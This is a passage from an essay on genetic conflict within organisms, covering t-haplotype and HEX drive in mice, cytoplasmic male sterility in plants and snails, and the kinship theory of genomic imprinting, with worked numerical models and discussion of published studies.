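Leaving home may benefit a mouse that carries the t-haplotype as well as the t-haplotype itself, so the behaviour need not be manipulation of the kind seen when a liver fluke makes an ant climb grass. Suppose a carrier male can expect three pups if he stays in a crowded barn and five if he leaves, after allowing for the risk of dying on the way. The t-haplotype would then be in an average of 2.7 pups if he stays and 4.5 if he leaves, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 for a gene on another chromosome. Selection on both favours leaving, so by Gardner and Úbeda's definition they are not in conflict over this decision.

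The t-haplotype could still conflict with the rest of the genome over risk, because selection on it could favour a journey too dangerous to benefit the other genes. Where females mate only once, the t-haplotype gets extra copies again through the male's carrier sons and grandsons, while a gene on another chromosome doesn't. Runge and Lindholm make a related point about females, which don't face sperm competition themselves but whose carrier sons may benefit from the move.

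To show manipulation, researchers would need evidence that carriers leave even when leaving reduces their own reproduction. The Zurich field studies could not follow the mice after they left. The simulations do not provide this evidence either, because Runge and colleagues gave the t-haplotype complete control over a carrier's decision to leave. The simulations show what selection on the t-haplotype would favour if no other gene could influence the behaviour.

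The difference in dispersal could also be a side effect of some other change in the block. Auclair, König and Lindholm (2013), in *A Selfish Genetic Element Influencing Longevity Correlates with Reactive Behavioural Traits*, found that carrier females were less active than other females and, in the barn, lived longer. Neither difference is obviously connected to leaving home. Other mice might drive carriers out, though tests on this population found no evidence that mice can recognize them. Runge and Lindholm think selection on the t-haplotype favoured dispersal directly, which is plausible, but the evidence that carriers behave differently is stronger than the evidence for the cause.

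### An element that kills embryos

The t-haplotype's toxin acts on sperm. Silva, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *A Vertebrate Toxin-Antidote System That Sabotages Mouse Embryogenesis*, describe an element on mouse chromosome 1 that acts on embryos instead. They call it HEX and present it as the first toxin-antidote system found in a vertebrate, although Presgraves and colleagues also call the t-haplotype a toxin-antidote system. Normal mice have about 50 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA at this site, and HEX has at least 800.

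When females with one copy of HEX mated with normal males, 65 per cent of the offspring inherited it. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a 2023 review, had attributed the bias to meiosis and suggested that the repeats helped pull the chromosome into the egg. Silva and colleagues found that embryos without HEX were dying shortly after they implanted in the womb. Normal embryos from normal parents survived just as well in a carrier's womb as in a normal one, so the carrier's womb was not killing the embryos without HEX. When the researchers moved embryos from carrier mothers into normal females, 63 per cent of the survivors still had HEX.

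The cause of the bias appears to be a protein, SP100, that a carrier mother puts into all her eggs. Embryos that inherit HEX make large amounts of a second protein, SP110, which counteracts it. Injecting normal embryos with the genetic instructions for SP100 damaged their DNA and stopped their development, and adding the instructions for SP110 largely prevented this. In another subspecies of house mouse, the HEX genes are much less active and the bias disappears.

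HEX is a real counterpart to the pup-killing gene that Okasha imagined. When it is rare, it too gains almost nothing unless the deaths leave more nourishment or milk for the survivors. For HEX to reach 65 per cent of the offspring, about 23 of every 50 embryos without it must die, but those deaths alone do not increase the number of offspring that have it. A male mouse, however, makes far more sperm than he needs. If he has no rival, disabling half of them may not reduce the number of pups he fathers, and sperm carrying the t-haplotype fertilise nearly all the eggs that the other sperm would have fertilised.

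### Where treating the animal as one agent goes wrong

A brood can have many more daughters than sons without any genetic conflict. In the same 1967 paper, Hamilton explained why this happens in some parasitic wasps. The sons compete with one another to mate with their sisters, so a mother gains little by producing more than a few. A biologist who treats the mother as an agent would therefore predict the sex ratio correctly.

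It would be a mistake to look for a similar benefit to an SR fly. Suppose females outnumber males three to one, with the average daughter leaving two offspring and the average son six. An ordinary male with five sons and five daughters has 40 grandchildren, while an SR male with ten daughters has only 20. Yet ten of those 20 inherit the SR chromosome, while only five of the ordinary male's 40 inherit his X. If we treated the fly as an agent, we would predict that he produces more sons as males become scarce. He continues to produce only daughters, as we would expect if the trait evolved because it helped his X spread.

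The mistake is easier to miss with the mouse. A carrier male whose mate has no other partner can have as many pups as a normal male, and only a DNA test of the pups would show anything odd. In a crowded barn he fathers few pups, and an observer might take him for a sick or inferior male. If he then left, the observer could reasonably say that he was making the best of poor prospects. The observer may well be right about that, but would be treating his damaged sperm as bad luck, when the damage results from the way the t-haplotype spreads. The observer would also have no reason to expect a lethal variant to remain common.

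These cases give some support to applying Okasha's condition one trait at a time. The fly's and the mouse's own goals don't explain what happens to their sperm, but the mouse's goal may explain why it leaves home. They also support Gardner's view that the choice of agent matters when different choices give different predictions, as they do for the fly's sex ratio.

Treating the driver as the agent can also mislead. If we knew only how SR and the t-haplotype are transmitted, we would expect SR to have wiped out its populations and two thirds of mice to be carriers. Both predictions are wrong, apparently in large part because females often mate with more than one male. If we know which gene benefits from a trait, we can explain why selection favours the trait, but we also need to know how the animals live to predict how common the gene will become.

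## Cytoplasmic male sterility in plants

Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which make both pollen and seeds. In some species, however, some plants, called females, make no working pollen and reproduce only through seeds. The cause is often a gene in the mitochondria. Biologists call this form of the condition cytoplasmic male sterility, after the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

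SR and the t-haplotype spread by disabling sperm that lack them. Plants usually pass on their mitochondria only through seeds, so a mitochondrial gene would gain nothing by disabling rival pollen. It can gain by stopping the plant from making pollen, if that leaves more resources for seeds. The English botanist Dan Lewis pointed out that this creates a conflict with the nuclear genes, which pass through both pollen and seeds. Ågren and Clark count Lewis's account among the earliest clear statements that genes in one organism can conflict.

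### How many extra seeds it takes

Every seed has one mother and one pollen parent, so if hermaphrodites don't fertilize themselves, a plant that makes 100 seeds also fathers an average of 100 seeds on other plants. A copy of a nuclear gene in that plant has a 50% chance of reaching each of these 200 seeds, but a mitochondrial gene reaches only the 100 that the plant makes itself.

| Seeds that inherit the gene | Hermaphrodite with 100 seeds | Female with 120 seeds | Female with 220 seeds |
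|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a nuclear gene | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| Mitochondrial gene | 100 | 120 | 220 |

A nuclear gene for male sterility loses the half of its transmission that goes through pollen, so it spreads only if seed output more than doubles. A mitochondrial gene loses no transmission, so it spreads with any increase in seed output. *The evolution and maintenance of trioecy with cytoplasmic male sterility* (Nguyen and Pannell, 2024) gives these conditions as g > 2 for the nuclear gene and g > 1 for the mitochondrial one, where g is a female's seed output divided by a hermaphrodite's.

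The outcomes also differ once females become common. If a share f of the plants are female and all seeds still get pollen, each hermaphrodite fathers (1 − f + gf)/(1 − f) seeds for every seed it makes, because fewer plants supply the pollen. A nuclear gene then does equally well in both sexes when

g = 1 + (1 − f + gf)/(1 − f), which gives f = (g − 2)/(2(g − 1))

With g at 3, females level off at a quarter of the population, and they stay below half whatever the value of g. A mitochondrial gene, however, is unaffected by the hermaphrodites' growing success as fathers, so the ratio of females to hermaphrodites grows by a factor of g in every generation. With g at 1.2, females would go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 25 generations. They would continue towards 100 per cent, at which point no plant would make pollen and the population would die out.

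By Gardner and Úbeda's definition, nuclear and mitochondrial genes conflict over a new female's sterility only when g is between 1 and 2. When g is above 2, selection on both sets of genes favours sterility while females are rare. Gardner and Úbeda class conflicts between nuclear and cytoplasmic genes as both origin and destination conflicts. Here the destination matters, because a mitochondrial gene is in all of the seeds a plant makes and none of those it fathers.

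Biologists can use the thresholds to infer where a sterility gene is. In the weed *Mercurialis annua*, females almost certainly produce less than 1.12 times as many seeds as hermaphrodites, according to *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua*. This is far below the doubling that a nuclear gene usually needs, which suggests that the gene is in the mitochondria. The inference is uncertain because a nuclear gene can spread with less than a doubling if hermaphrodites often fertilize themselves and their inbred offspring do badly.

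Some populations of this weed also contain males, which may help explain why females stay rare. A female's sons inherit her mitochondria but cannot pass them on. In Nguyen and Pannell's model, when a population has no males and plenty of pollen, any sterility gene that can enter it will take it over. Males can prevent this if they still make working pollen when they inherit the gene.

### How mitochondria stop pollen and nuclear genes restore it

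The mitochondrial genes responsible usually arise by accident when mitochondrial DNA is rearranged. *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* describes them as pieces of ordinary mitochondrial genes fused to DNA that resembles no known working gene. Their products sit in the mitochondrion's inner membrane and probably interfere with its function. It is mostly unclear why this ruins the pollen but not the rest of the plant.

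In one type of male-sterile rice, a mitochondrial gene called *orf79* encodes a small toxic protein. Nuclear genes called restorers counteract such effects. Two of them, *Rf1a* and *Rf1b*, encode proteins that enter the mitochondria, where one cuts the RNA copy of *orf79* and the other causes it to break down (*PPR proteins in plants* reviews the evidence). Without this RNA, the cell can't make the toxin, and the plant produces pollen again.

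Plant breeders use both male sterility and restorer genes to produce hybrid crops. A male-sterile plant can't fertilize itself, so all its seeds are hybrids with the variety grown beside it. If that variety carries a restorer gene, the crop a farmer grows from those seeds will make pollen and set grain.

Most known restorers belong to a large family of genes whose proteins each recognize particular RNA sequences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Chicken or egg?*, compare two accounts of how restorers evolved. In the "arms race" account, a sterility gene appears first and selection then favours nuclear genes that silence it, which in turn favours new sterility genes. In the "pre-adaptation" account, the restorer already had another function in the mitochondria and happened to work against the new sterility gene.

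There is evidence for both accounts. Restorer-like genes have changed faster than the rest of their family, and the changes that selection favoured are concentrated on the surface that binds RNA, as one would expect if the targets kept changing. In rice, related genes in a single cluster on chromosome 10 counteract different sterility genes. But versions of the rice restorer *Rf4* exist in ancient wild species, while the sterility gene it silences seems to be recent. Maize plants that lose the restorer *Rf2* develop abnormally even without a sterility gene. Wang and colleagues see no need to choose between the two accounts, which are easily compatible because an existing gene may supply the first defence and later conflict may reshape its duplicates.

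### How common females are in the wild

*How Do Females Persist?*, a study of thistles, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of flowering plant species have females living among hermaphrodites. Females average about a quarter of the plants in those species, but *Do Genetic Drift and Gene Flow Affect the Geographic Distribution* gives a range from none to all of the plants in some groups. In North American populations of bladder campion (*Silene vulgaris*), a well-studied example, females make up between 0 and 70 per cent of plants (*Scale dependence of sex ratio in wild plant populations*). Mitochondrial genes stop the pollen-bearing organs from developing, and nuclear restorer genes can block this effect.

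A restorer has a large advantage when females are common. Suppose that of every 100 plants, 70 are females with 120 seeds each and 30 are hermaphrodites with 100 each. Together they make 11,400 seeds, so each hermaphrodite fathers 380. A copy of a nuclear gene in a female reaches 60 seeds. If a restorer turned that plant back into a hermaphrodite, the same copy would reach 240.

*Silene, a versatile model system* argues that restorers must somehow harm the plants that carry them, since otherwise their advantage would spread them to every plant and females would disappear. One possible cause of harm is that a restorer protein sometimes binds to the wrong RNA and disrupts normal mitochondrial function. If so, restorers would decline wherever sterility genes were rare, because most plants carrying restorers would be harmed without any benefit.

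Wang and colleagues also suggest that male sterility persists because it brings other advantages, such as tolerance of drought or salt. Some male-sterile crop lines seem hardier. But the persistence of male sterility is weak evidence for such benefits, because a mitochondrial sterility gene can spread by slightly increasing seed production, even if it doesn't benefit the plant as a whole.

### The same conflict in a snail

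Until recently, biologists knew of this conflict only in plants. David et al. (2022), in *Extreme mitochondrial DNA divergence underlies genetic conflict over sex determination*, reported the first animal case, in the hermaphroditic freshwater snail *Physa acuta*. Some of the snails could not father offspring in controlled crosses, and their anatomy and behaviour also suggested that their male function was suppressed. The difference between their mitochondrial DNA and their neighbours' was as large as the difference between groups of snails that separated 475 million years ago, because their lineage had mutated extraordinarily fast.

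Male sterility alone would not have established a conflict. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation*, a 2017 study of flatworms, notes that a mitochondrial mutation that sterilizes male fruit flies on some nuclear backgrounds may simply be harmful. Sterility gives the mutation no obvious advantage, because a male fly passes on no mitochondria and, unlike a hermaphrodite snail, can't use the resources he saves to make eggs.

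The snails have a generation time of about two months, so it is practical to watch the conflict evolve. Laugier, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Declines in the Presence of Resistant Nuclear Backgrounds*, put snails with sterility-causing mitochondria into laboratory populations where restorers were common. Those mitochondria declined over 11 generations, with a disadvantage of about 20 per cent per generation. At that rate, a type that began in half of the snails would be in about 8 per cent by the end.

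This is roughly what models require for sterility genes and restorers to coexist. Once restorers are common, the sterility gene no longer leads to extra eggs, and if it also reduces its carriers' fitness, it declines. Restorers then become less useful, which can allow the sterility gene to spread again. The experiment showed only the decline, and the reason for the reduced fitness is not fully known. Eggs laid by isolated snails with the sterility-causing mitochondria hatched less often, but the difference was less than 20 per cent.

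### Hidden sterility

If a restorer spreads to every plant in a population, all of them make pollen, which hides the sterility gene still in their mitochondria. Biologists can reveal the gene by crossing these plants with plants from a population that never had the restorer. Offspring get their mitochondria from the mother, so the cross should produce male-sterile plants only when the mothers come from the population with the hidden gene.

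In *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past*, Gobron, Waszczak and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a hermaphrodite that mostly fertilizes itself. They crossed a line from Tajikistan with one from Italy. When the Tajik plant was the mother, the offspring set no seed, but offspring of the reverse cross were fertile. The sterile plants produced seeds when the researchers pollinated them by hand, so only their pollen had failed.

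The team then crossed 20 other lines, as mothers, with Italian pollen. Ten of them, all from Central Asia, gave sterile offspring. One Kazakh line had almost the same mitochondria as the Tajik line but gave fertile offspring. By comparing the two, the researchers found a mitochondrial gene, *orf117Sha*, that probably causes the sterility. More than a third of the lines in the mainly Central Asian branch of the species carry it. Gobron and colleagues infer that the gene once produced female plants, when plants of this species mostly fertilized each other rather than themselves.

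Sometimes the sterility appears a generation later, because first-generation hybrids also inherit a restorer from their mother's nucleus. Aalto, Koelewijn and Savolainen (2013), in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Contributes to Hybrid Incompatibility Between Subspecies of Arabidopsis lyrata*, crossed plants from Norway and North Carolina. Among second-generation hybrids with Norwegian mitochondria, almost a quarter were male-sterile. When the team crossed first-generation hybrids with North Carolinian pollen donors, almost half of the offspring were male-sterile. If Norwegian plants carried a single dominant restorer, a quarter of the plants in the first group and half in the second would lack it. However, only 60 per cent of the plants that lacked the restorer were sterile, so this explanation fits less closely than the proportions suggest.

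Aalto and colleagues also found no trade-off between male fertility and seed production. The cross therefore provides evidence of a hidden sterility gene, but not of the extra seeds that supposedly made it spread. The increase in seeds may have been too small to detect or may have depended on conditions in the wild.

Hybrids could also be sterile because nuclear proteins, which evolved together with the mitochondrial or chloroplast proteins of their own species, fit badly with those of another. *Causes and consequences of cytonuclear incompatibility in hybrids of flowering plants* (Shahbazi, Sharbrough and colleagues, 2026) reviews many cases of this mismatch. It too can make the result depend on which plant is the mother, with no selfish gene involved. But a general mismatch would often harm growth or seeds as well, and it gives no reason to expect a nuclear gene that silences one odd mitochondrial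 gene.

The best evidence that conflict produced the hidden pairs comes from monkeyflowers. Case, Finseth and colleagues (2016), in *Selfish evolution of cytonuclear hybrid incompatibility in Mimulus*, studied a population at Iron Mountain whose mitochondrial sterility gene shows its effect only in hybrids with another species. They found signs that selection had recently spread one version of the DNA around the restorers through the population. A comparison population at Cone Peak lacked this pattern. If the restorers had spread by chance, that would not explain why these signs appear in the population with the sterility gene.

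### Whether the plant tolerates its sterility

These crosses are a good test of whether Wilson's alternative to Okasha's account, that the plant tolerates its sterility, predicts anything.

Both parents of the sterile thale cress make working pollen, so neither has any sterility to tolerate. Treating the parents as agents gives a biologist no reason to expect sterile offspring, and even less reason to expect sterility only when the Tajik plant is the mother. Someone who knows how mitochondrial genes spread, and how restorer genes mask their effects, can predict the direction of the effect. They can also predict that the sterile plants will still be able to set seed, and that the right nuclear genes from the mother's population will restore pollen production.

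Wilson could say that the hybrid tolerates its mitochondria because it cannot stop them. This account fits the crosses only because it relies on restorer genes and maternal inheritance, which are part of the explanation it was supposed to replace.

A more substantial reading is that the plant would lose more by restoring its pollen than it would gain. That is a prediction, but it looks doubtful in the ordinary case. If a female produces 120 seeds and a hermaphrodite 100, restoring a female's pollen when females are rare raises a nuclear gene's transmission from 60 seeds to 100. Restoration would have to reduce the plant's total reproduction by more than 40 per cent to stop being worthwhile. Where 70 per cent of plants are female, the reduction would have to exceed 75 per cent. A restorer that reduces reproduction by much less than this can still be scarce if it also harms the many plants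 with normal mitochondria. A female in such a population would do better with the restorer but hasn't inherited one, which is not what people normally mean by tolerance.

The plant's goal of reproducing can still explain some effects of male sterility, and sometimes the sterility itself. If a plant more than doubled its seed output by not making pollen, sterility would serve its reproduction while females were rare. Even when the gain is smaller, a plant whose pollen has already failed does best by putting the saved resources into seeds, which benefits both its nuclear and mitochondrial genes. A biologist can then explain the extra seeds by the plant's goal, but must refer to the mitochondrial gene to explain why the pollen failed.

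## Genomic imprinting: the kinship theory, its evidence and its rivals

A plant's mitochondrial and nuclear genes conflict because they reach the next generation by different routes. The two copies of an ordinary gene take the same route and gain equally whenever their carrier has another offspring. They can still conflict over the carrier's relatives, because a half-sibling shares only one of the carrier's parents. This makes no difference for most genes, since both copies behave the same way whichever parent they came from. But in a small minority of genes, the copy from one parent is active and the copy from the other is silent or nearly so, a pattern called genomic imprinting.

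A gene's maternal and paternal copies may have identical DNA sequences. While sperm and eggs form, cells add chemical marks to certain genes, and males and females mark different ones. The marks last in the offspring's body and affect how active each copy is. When the offspring makes its own sperm or eggs, its cells replace the old marks with those of its own sex, so the copies a man inherited from his mother carry paternal marks when he passes them on. Wilkins (2014), in *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10*, counts more than 100 imprinted genes in mice and over 50 in humans. Flowering plants also have imprinting. Pires and Grossniklaus (2014), in *Different yet similar*, conclude that it evolved separately in plants and mammals, in both cases alongside ways for the mother to nourish her embryos.

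The evolution of imprinting is puzzling because imprinting removes the protection that a second working copy of a gene gives an animal when the first has a harmful mutation. Imprinting must have some benefit that outweighs this loss, at least for some of the genes involved.

### Haig's theory

The most widely accepted explanation is David Haig's kinship theory. Haig (1997), in *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting*, adapted inclusive fitness by giving an individual's maternal and paternal copies separate values of relatedness to its kin. Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, applies this to a mother's care. Suppose that extra care brings a benefit B to one child and a cost C to the mother's other offspring. The child's maternal copies have a relatedness of one half to those offspring. The relatedness of its paternal copies, r_p, is lower if some of them have other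 fathers. Selection on the two sets of copies then favours different behaviour whenever

r_p < B/C < ½

For example, an infant that takes more milk might raise its own chance of survival by 0.1 and reduce the number of its surviving siblings by 0.3. A maternal copy gains 0.1 and loses half of 0.3, or 0.15, so selection on it opposes taking the milk. If all the siblings have different fathers, a paternal copy loses nothing. If half of them share the infant's father, it loses 0.075, still less than the 0.1 it gains. A sibling is equally likely to carry either copy only if the mother always has the same mate. Gardner and Úbeda call this conflict between maternal and paternal copies an origin conflict.

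A gene whose activity doesn't depend on which parent it came from can only produce a compromise between the maternal and paternal optima, as in the earlier half-sibling example. Imprinting allows a gene to have one effect when it comes from the mother and another when it comes from the father.

### Why one copy falls silent

Faria, Varela and Gardner (2017), in *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting*, explain why selection for different levels of activity in a gene's two copies should shut one copy down completely rather than just make it less active.

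Suppose a gene's product makes a fetus grow, and a total of 10 units would be best for the paternal copy and 6 for the maternal copy. Each copy begins by making 4. Selection favours paternal copies that make more and maternal copies that make less. If the paternal copy rises to 5 and the maternal copy falls to 3, the total is still 8, so selection continues to favour both changes. Eventually the maternal copy makes nothing and can no longer offset increases by the paternal copy, which can then rise to 10.

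If the product slows growth, the same reasoning predicts that the paternal copy will be silent and the maternal copy active. Biologists call this the "loudest voice prevails" principle, because the copy that benefits from more of the product is always the active one. The principle doesn't predict how big the fetus will be, because paternal copies should be active at genes that promote growth and maternal copies at genes that restrain it.

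### The mouse growth genes

Biologists had described the first two imprinted genes in mice by 1990, and both fit this pattern. *Igf2* makes a growth factor, and only the paternal copy is active. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that carries unwanted molecules to the part of the cell that digests them, and only the maternal copy is active. In mammals the receptor has also evolved a site that binds the growth factor, and Trivers reports that it destroys about 70 per cent of what *Igf2* produces. He estimates that *Igf2* makes a mouse 40 per cent larger at birth and that *Igf2r* makes it 30 per cent smaller. If the two genes had the same interests, making less growth factor would take fewer resources than making it and then destroying most of it.

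Researchers have tested the effects of parental origin by altering one parent's copy of a gene at a time. Mice that inherit a broken *Igf2* from their father are small. In *Postnatal Survival of Mice with Maternal Duplication of Distal Chromosome 7*, researchers also switched on the normally silent maternal copy in such mice, which then weighed about as much as normal mice at six weeks. The maternal copy evidently works, and only imprinting keeps it silent. Mice with two active, working copies grow larger than normal.

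*Maternal Transmission of a Humanised Igf2r Allele* (Hughes, Frago and colleagues, 2013) reports that mice without a working maternal copy of *Igf2r* grow disproportionately large and die around birth. That result alone doesn't show that insulin-like growth factor 2 (IGF2) is responsible, because the receptor also binds other molecules. *Maternal transmission of an Igf2r domain 11* describes a more precise experiment, which mutated the part of the receptor that binds IGF2. Mice that inherited the mutation from their mothers also grew too large, and some died.

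The two genes therefore have opposite effects, and in each the active copy is the one the kinship theory predicts. However, the philosopher David Spurrett points out in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* that both copies of *Igf2r* are active in primates. The theory doesn't by itself explain why primates should differ from mice.

### What the contest costs

When a mouse without the receptor dies, it has grown past the size that is best for either set of genes, so even the paternal copies that made it grow do not benefit. Kennedy and Higginson (2025) argue in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* that dangers like this help determine which side prevails. As opposing genes become more active, they may become more erratic or disturb traits over which there is no conflict. The fetus also comes to depend on a balance between two strong effects, and losing either can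 be disastrous.

In their model, a mother divides a resource between two offspring, and the contest takes place inside the first. If that offspring receives a share y, it gains 1 − (1 − y)² in fitness and the second gains 1 − y². Both offspring have diminishing returns, so the first little bit is worth more than the last. A gene copy with relatedness r to the second offspring does best at the share that maximizes

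1 − (1 − y)² + r(1 − y²)

The slope of this expression is 2(1 − y) − 2ry, and setting it to zero gives

y = 1/(1 + r)

For maternal copies, r is 1/2, so the best share is 2/3. If the second offspring always has a different father, r is 0 for paternal copies, and their best outcome is for the first offspring to take everything.

Let m be the effort of the maternal copies and p that of the paternal copies, where effort means how strongly they push the fetus towards their own optimum. If the efforts are equal, the share is midway between 2/3 and 1, at 5/6. Otherwise it is

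y = 5/6 + (p − m)/6

The contest also reduces the fetus's fitness by λ((p + m)/2)², where λ measures how risky the contest is. Suppose for now that the second offspring can't use resources that become available if the first is harmed.

At a share of 5/6, the second offspring has very little, so a small transfer helps it a great deal. The maternal copies therefore gain more from shifting the share than the paternal copies do, and selection favours more maternal effort. The contest settles at a share of 0.8. When λ is 0.1, m is about 0.77 and p about 0.57. Their average is 0.67, so the fetus loses 0.1 × 0.67², or about 0.044, in fitness.

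Both the maternal and paternal copies would have done better without the contest. Compared with a fetus that receives 5/6 uncontested, this one is about 0.057 worse off, partly because it receives a smaller share. Its sibling is about 0.054 better off. When these changes are weighted by relatedness, the paternal copies lose 0.057 and the maternal copies lose 0.029. But if neither set of copies were making any effort, selection would favour a little effort by either. Haig has suggested that opposing genes might evolve to produce an intermediate outcome and avoid the wasted effort, though Trivers calls this only a theoretical possibility.

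The share of 0.8 is also the best share for a gene whose activity doesn't depend on its origin, since its average relatedness to the sibling is one quarter and 1/(1 + ¼) is 0.8. The shares match because, in this version of the model, additional effort reduces both sides' fitness equally, so they stop where they would gain equally from more effort. That is also the share that best serves the average of their interests. A biologist who treated the fetus as an agent maximizing its own inclusive fitness would therefore predict its share exactly, but could not explain why it loses 0.044 of its fitness in obtaining that share.

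Even the prediction about the share fails if harm to the first offspring benefits the sibling. If a fetus dies early, for instance, its mother may have more to give the next one. The harm is then a smaller loss to the maternal copies than to the paternal copies, and selection favours more maternal effort. If the sibling recovers everything that the first offspring loses, the share falls to 0.75.

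A more dangerous contest harms the fetus less, because selection favours much less effort on both sides. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share is still 0.8, but the efforts fall to about 0.32 and 0.12, and the loss falls from 0.044 to about 0.015.

The order in which genes act can also matter. If the paternal copies act first and the maternal copies respond, the share is about 0.76 when λ is 0.1 and 0.85 when it is 0.3. In the riskier case, the early paternal effort leaves much less risk that the maternal copies could benefit from adding. This version assumes that genes respond to what opposing genes have done in the same body, which nobody has tested. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk rises with effort in a real conflict either, so the figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates for mice or humans.

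### Promiscuous and monogamous mice

If the two offspring always have the same father, the optima in the model coincide and effort on both sides is zero. A species' mating habits should therefore affect how its imprinted genes evolve. Researchers can test this by comparing two North American mice, the promiscuous *Peromyscus maniculatus* and the largely monogamous *Peromyscus polionotus*.

In the promiscuous species, selection should have produced paternal copies that strongly promote growth and maternal copies that strongly restrain it. Both effects should be weaker in the monogamous species. A hybrid with a promiscuous father and a monogamous mother should therefore grow large, because its maternal copies restrain growth too weakly to offset its paternal ones. A hybrid from the reverse cross should be small. Vrana and colleagues crossed the species and found growth differences that support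 the theory, according to *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* (Ashbrook and Hager, 2013).

But the monogamous species has kept imprinting at some of the genes the researchers examined, which the theory did not predict. It is plausible that selection to reactivate a silent copy is weak, or that the species is less monogamous than it seems. But if both explanations are available, almost no pattern of imprinting in a monogamous species would count against the theory. The hybrids' growth is better evidence because the theory predicts which cross should produce the larger young, although this evidence comes from only one pair of species.

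### Suckling, sleep and appetite

After birth, the same conflict should continue over milk. Mokkonen and Crespi (2015), in *Genomic conflicts and sexual antagonism in human health*, reviewed imprinted genes that affect suckling or oxytocin, a hormone that helps infants form an attachment to their mothers. Mouse pups suckle less if researchers disable *Peg3*, *Magel2* or *Gnasxl*, which are active only on the paternal copy. Pups without *Magel2* also have far fewer oxytocin-producing cells in the brain, and a single injection of oxytocin after birth can rescue them. The reduced suckling fits the kinship theory, which predicts that paternal copies promote behaviour that gets more from the mother.

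In humans, *MAGEL2* belongs to a cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. Children who lack the father's copy of the cluster have Prader-Willi syndrome, and those who lack the mother's copy have Angelman syndrome. Infants with Prader-Willi syndrome suck and cry weakly and sleep a great deal. Infants with Angelman syndrome wake often at night and suckle for longer than usual, though with poor coordination.

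Haig connects the difference in sleep to the spacing of births. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays a mother's return to fertility, which can benefit the infant. In rural Senegal, 16 per cent of children died in their second year if a younger sibling was born in that year, compared with 4 per cent of other children. Later siblings may have different fathers, so selection on an infant's paternal copies should favour a longer delay than selection on its maternal copies. If the normal paternal copies promote waking and suckling, an infant without them should sleep more and suckle less, as infants with Prader-Willi syndrome do.

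After weaning, however, children with Prader-Willi syndrome develop an insatiable appetite and often become obese, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts. Haig and Wharton proposed that a child who eats more solid food drinks less milk, which takes more of the mother's resources to provide than solid food does. Paternal copies might then restrain the appetite for solid food and so keep the child on milk. Úbeda (2008), in *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, objects that it is unclear why the child should replace milk with solid food when it could have both.

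Úbeda's own explanation is that fathers provide more after weaning. A child who takes food from its father leaves less for any children he has with other mothers. Those children can share the child's paternal gene copies but not its maternal ones, so selection on paternal copies may now favour restraint. In Úbeda's model, this reversal can happen even if the father still contributes less than the mother. Arctic wolf fathers show the required change in care, regurgitating food for their pups four times as often in the second half of the summer, after weaning. Úbeda knew of no data comparing human hunter-gatherer fathers' contributions before and after weaning.

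Both explanations could be right, but biologists devised them to account for symptoms they already knew about. Úbeda's seems easier to test, because the reversal should be absent in species whose fathers provide nothing. The syndromes are also an imperfect guide to what the genes normally do, because each usually results from the loss of several genes at once and both involve learning disabilities that no theory of parental care predicts.

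### Honeybee workers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mammals and their mothers, but honeybees provide another test. A queen mates with many males, and workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into sons. The queen's sons also develop from unfertilized eggs, so they have no father. If a worker helps to raise one of them, he has an even chance of carrying her maternal copy of a gene and no chance of carrying her paternal copy. If she lays an egg herself, each copy has an even chance of being passed to her son. Selection on paternal copies should therefore favour egg-laying by workers more strongly than selection on maternal copies does.

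In 2016 Galbraith and colleagues reported crosses in both directions between two honeybee stocks. The hybrid workers resembled their father's stock in traits connected with reproduction. Paternal gene copies were also more active than maternal ones overall, especially in workers that had become reproductive. This is valuable support because the theory predicted the direction of the effect in animals very different from mammals. It is less clear that the bees have the kind of imprinting found in mammals. The 2017 review *Do social insects support Haig's kin theory* cites evidence of imprinting in insects but also a study that casts doubt on it.

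### Rival theories

Several imprinted genes that affect growth follow the kinship theory's pattern, but Ashbrook and Hager acknowledge that a significant number of imprinted genes don't. Other theories might explain some of these. In *The evolution of genomic imprinting*, Patten, Ross and colleagues (2014) point to a basic difference between the kinship theory and its two main rivals. In the kinship theory, imprinting changes how much of a gene's product the body makes, whereas in the rival theories it changes which of two alleles the body uses, and so which parent the offspring resembles.

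One rival theory attributes imprinting to alleles that benefit one sex and harm the other. If large size helps males but not females, males that become fathers will tend to have alleles for large size, and females that become mothers will tend to have alleles for small size. A son would then do better, on average, to use his father's copy of the gene, and a daughter to use her mother's. This theory predicts that the active copy will sometimes depend on the offspring's sex, which the kinship theory gives no general reason to expect. The rival theory also doesn't require females to have offspring by several males. Researchers have found imprinting effects that differ between male and female mice, but Ashbrook and Hager report that the patterns were not the predicted ones. They suggest that the selection applied to those mice may explain the mismatch.

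The other main rival is the coadaptation theory, proposed by Wolf and Hager (2006) in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*. A pup may do better if its traits suit its mother's, for example if its appetite matches her milk supply. The mother always carries the gene copy the pup inherited from her but may not carry the one it inherited from its father, so a match is more likely if the pup uses only the maternal copy. The theory predicts that the maternal copy will be the active one in most imprinted genes, while the kinship theory predicts that either copy may be active, depending on what the gene does.

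By 2013, a database listed more maternally than paternally active genes in mice (64 to 47) but fewer in humans (81 to 95), so the counts don't settle the matter. Supporters of coadaptation can reply that it applies only to genes involved in interactions between mother and offspring. Mouse pups also receive better care from foster mothers of their own mother's strain, which suggests that pups and mothers suit each other. This fits the theory's starting point but doesn't show that imprinting produces the match.

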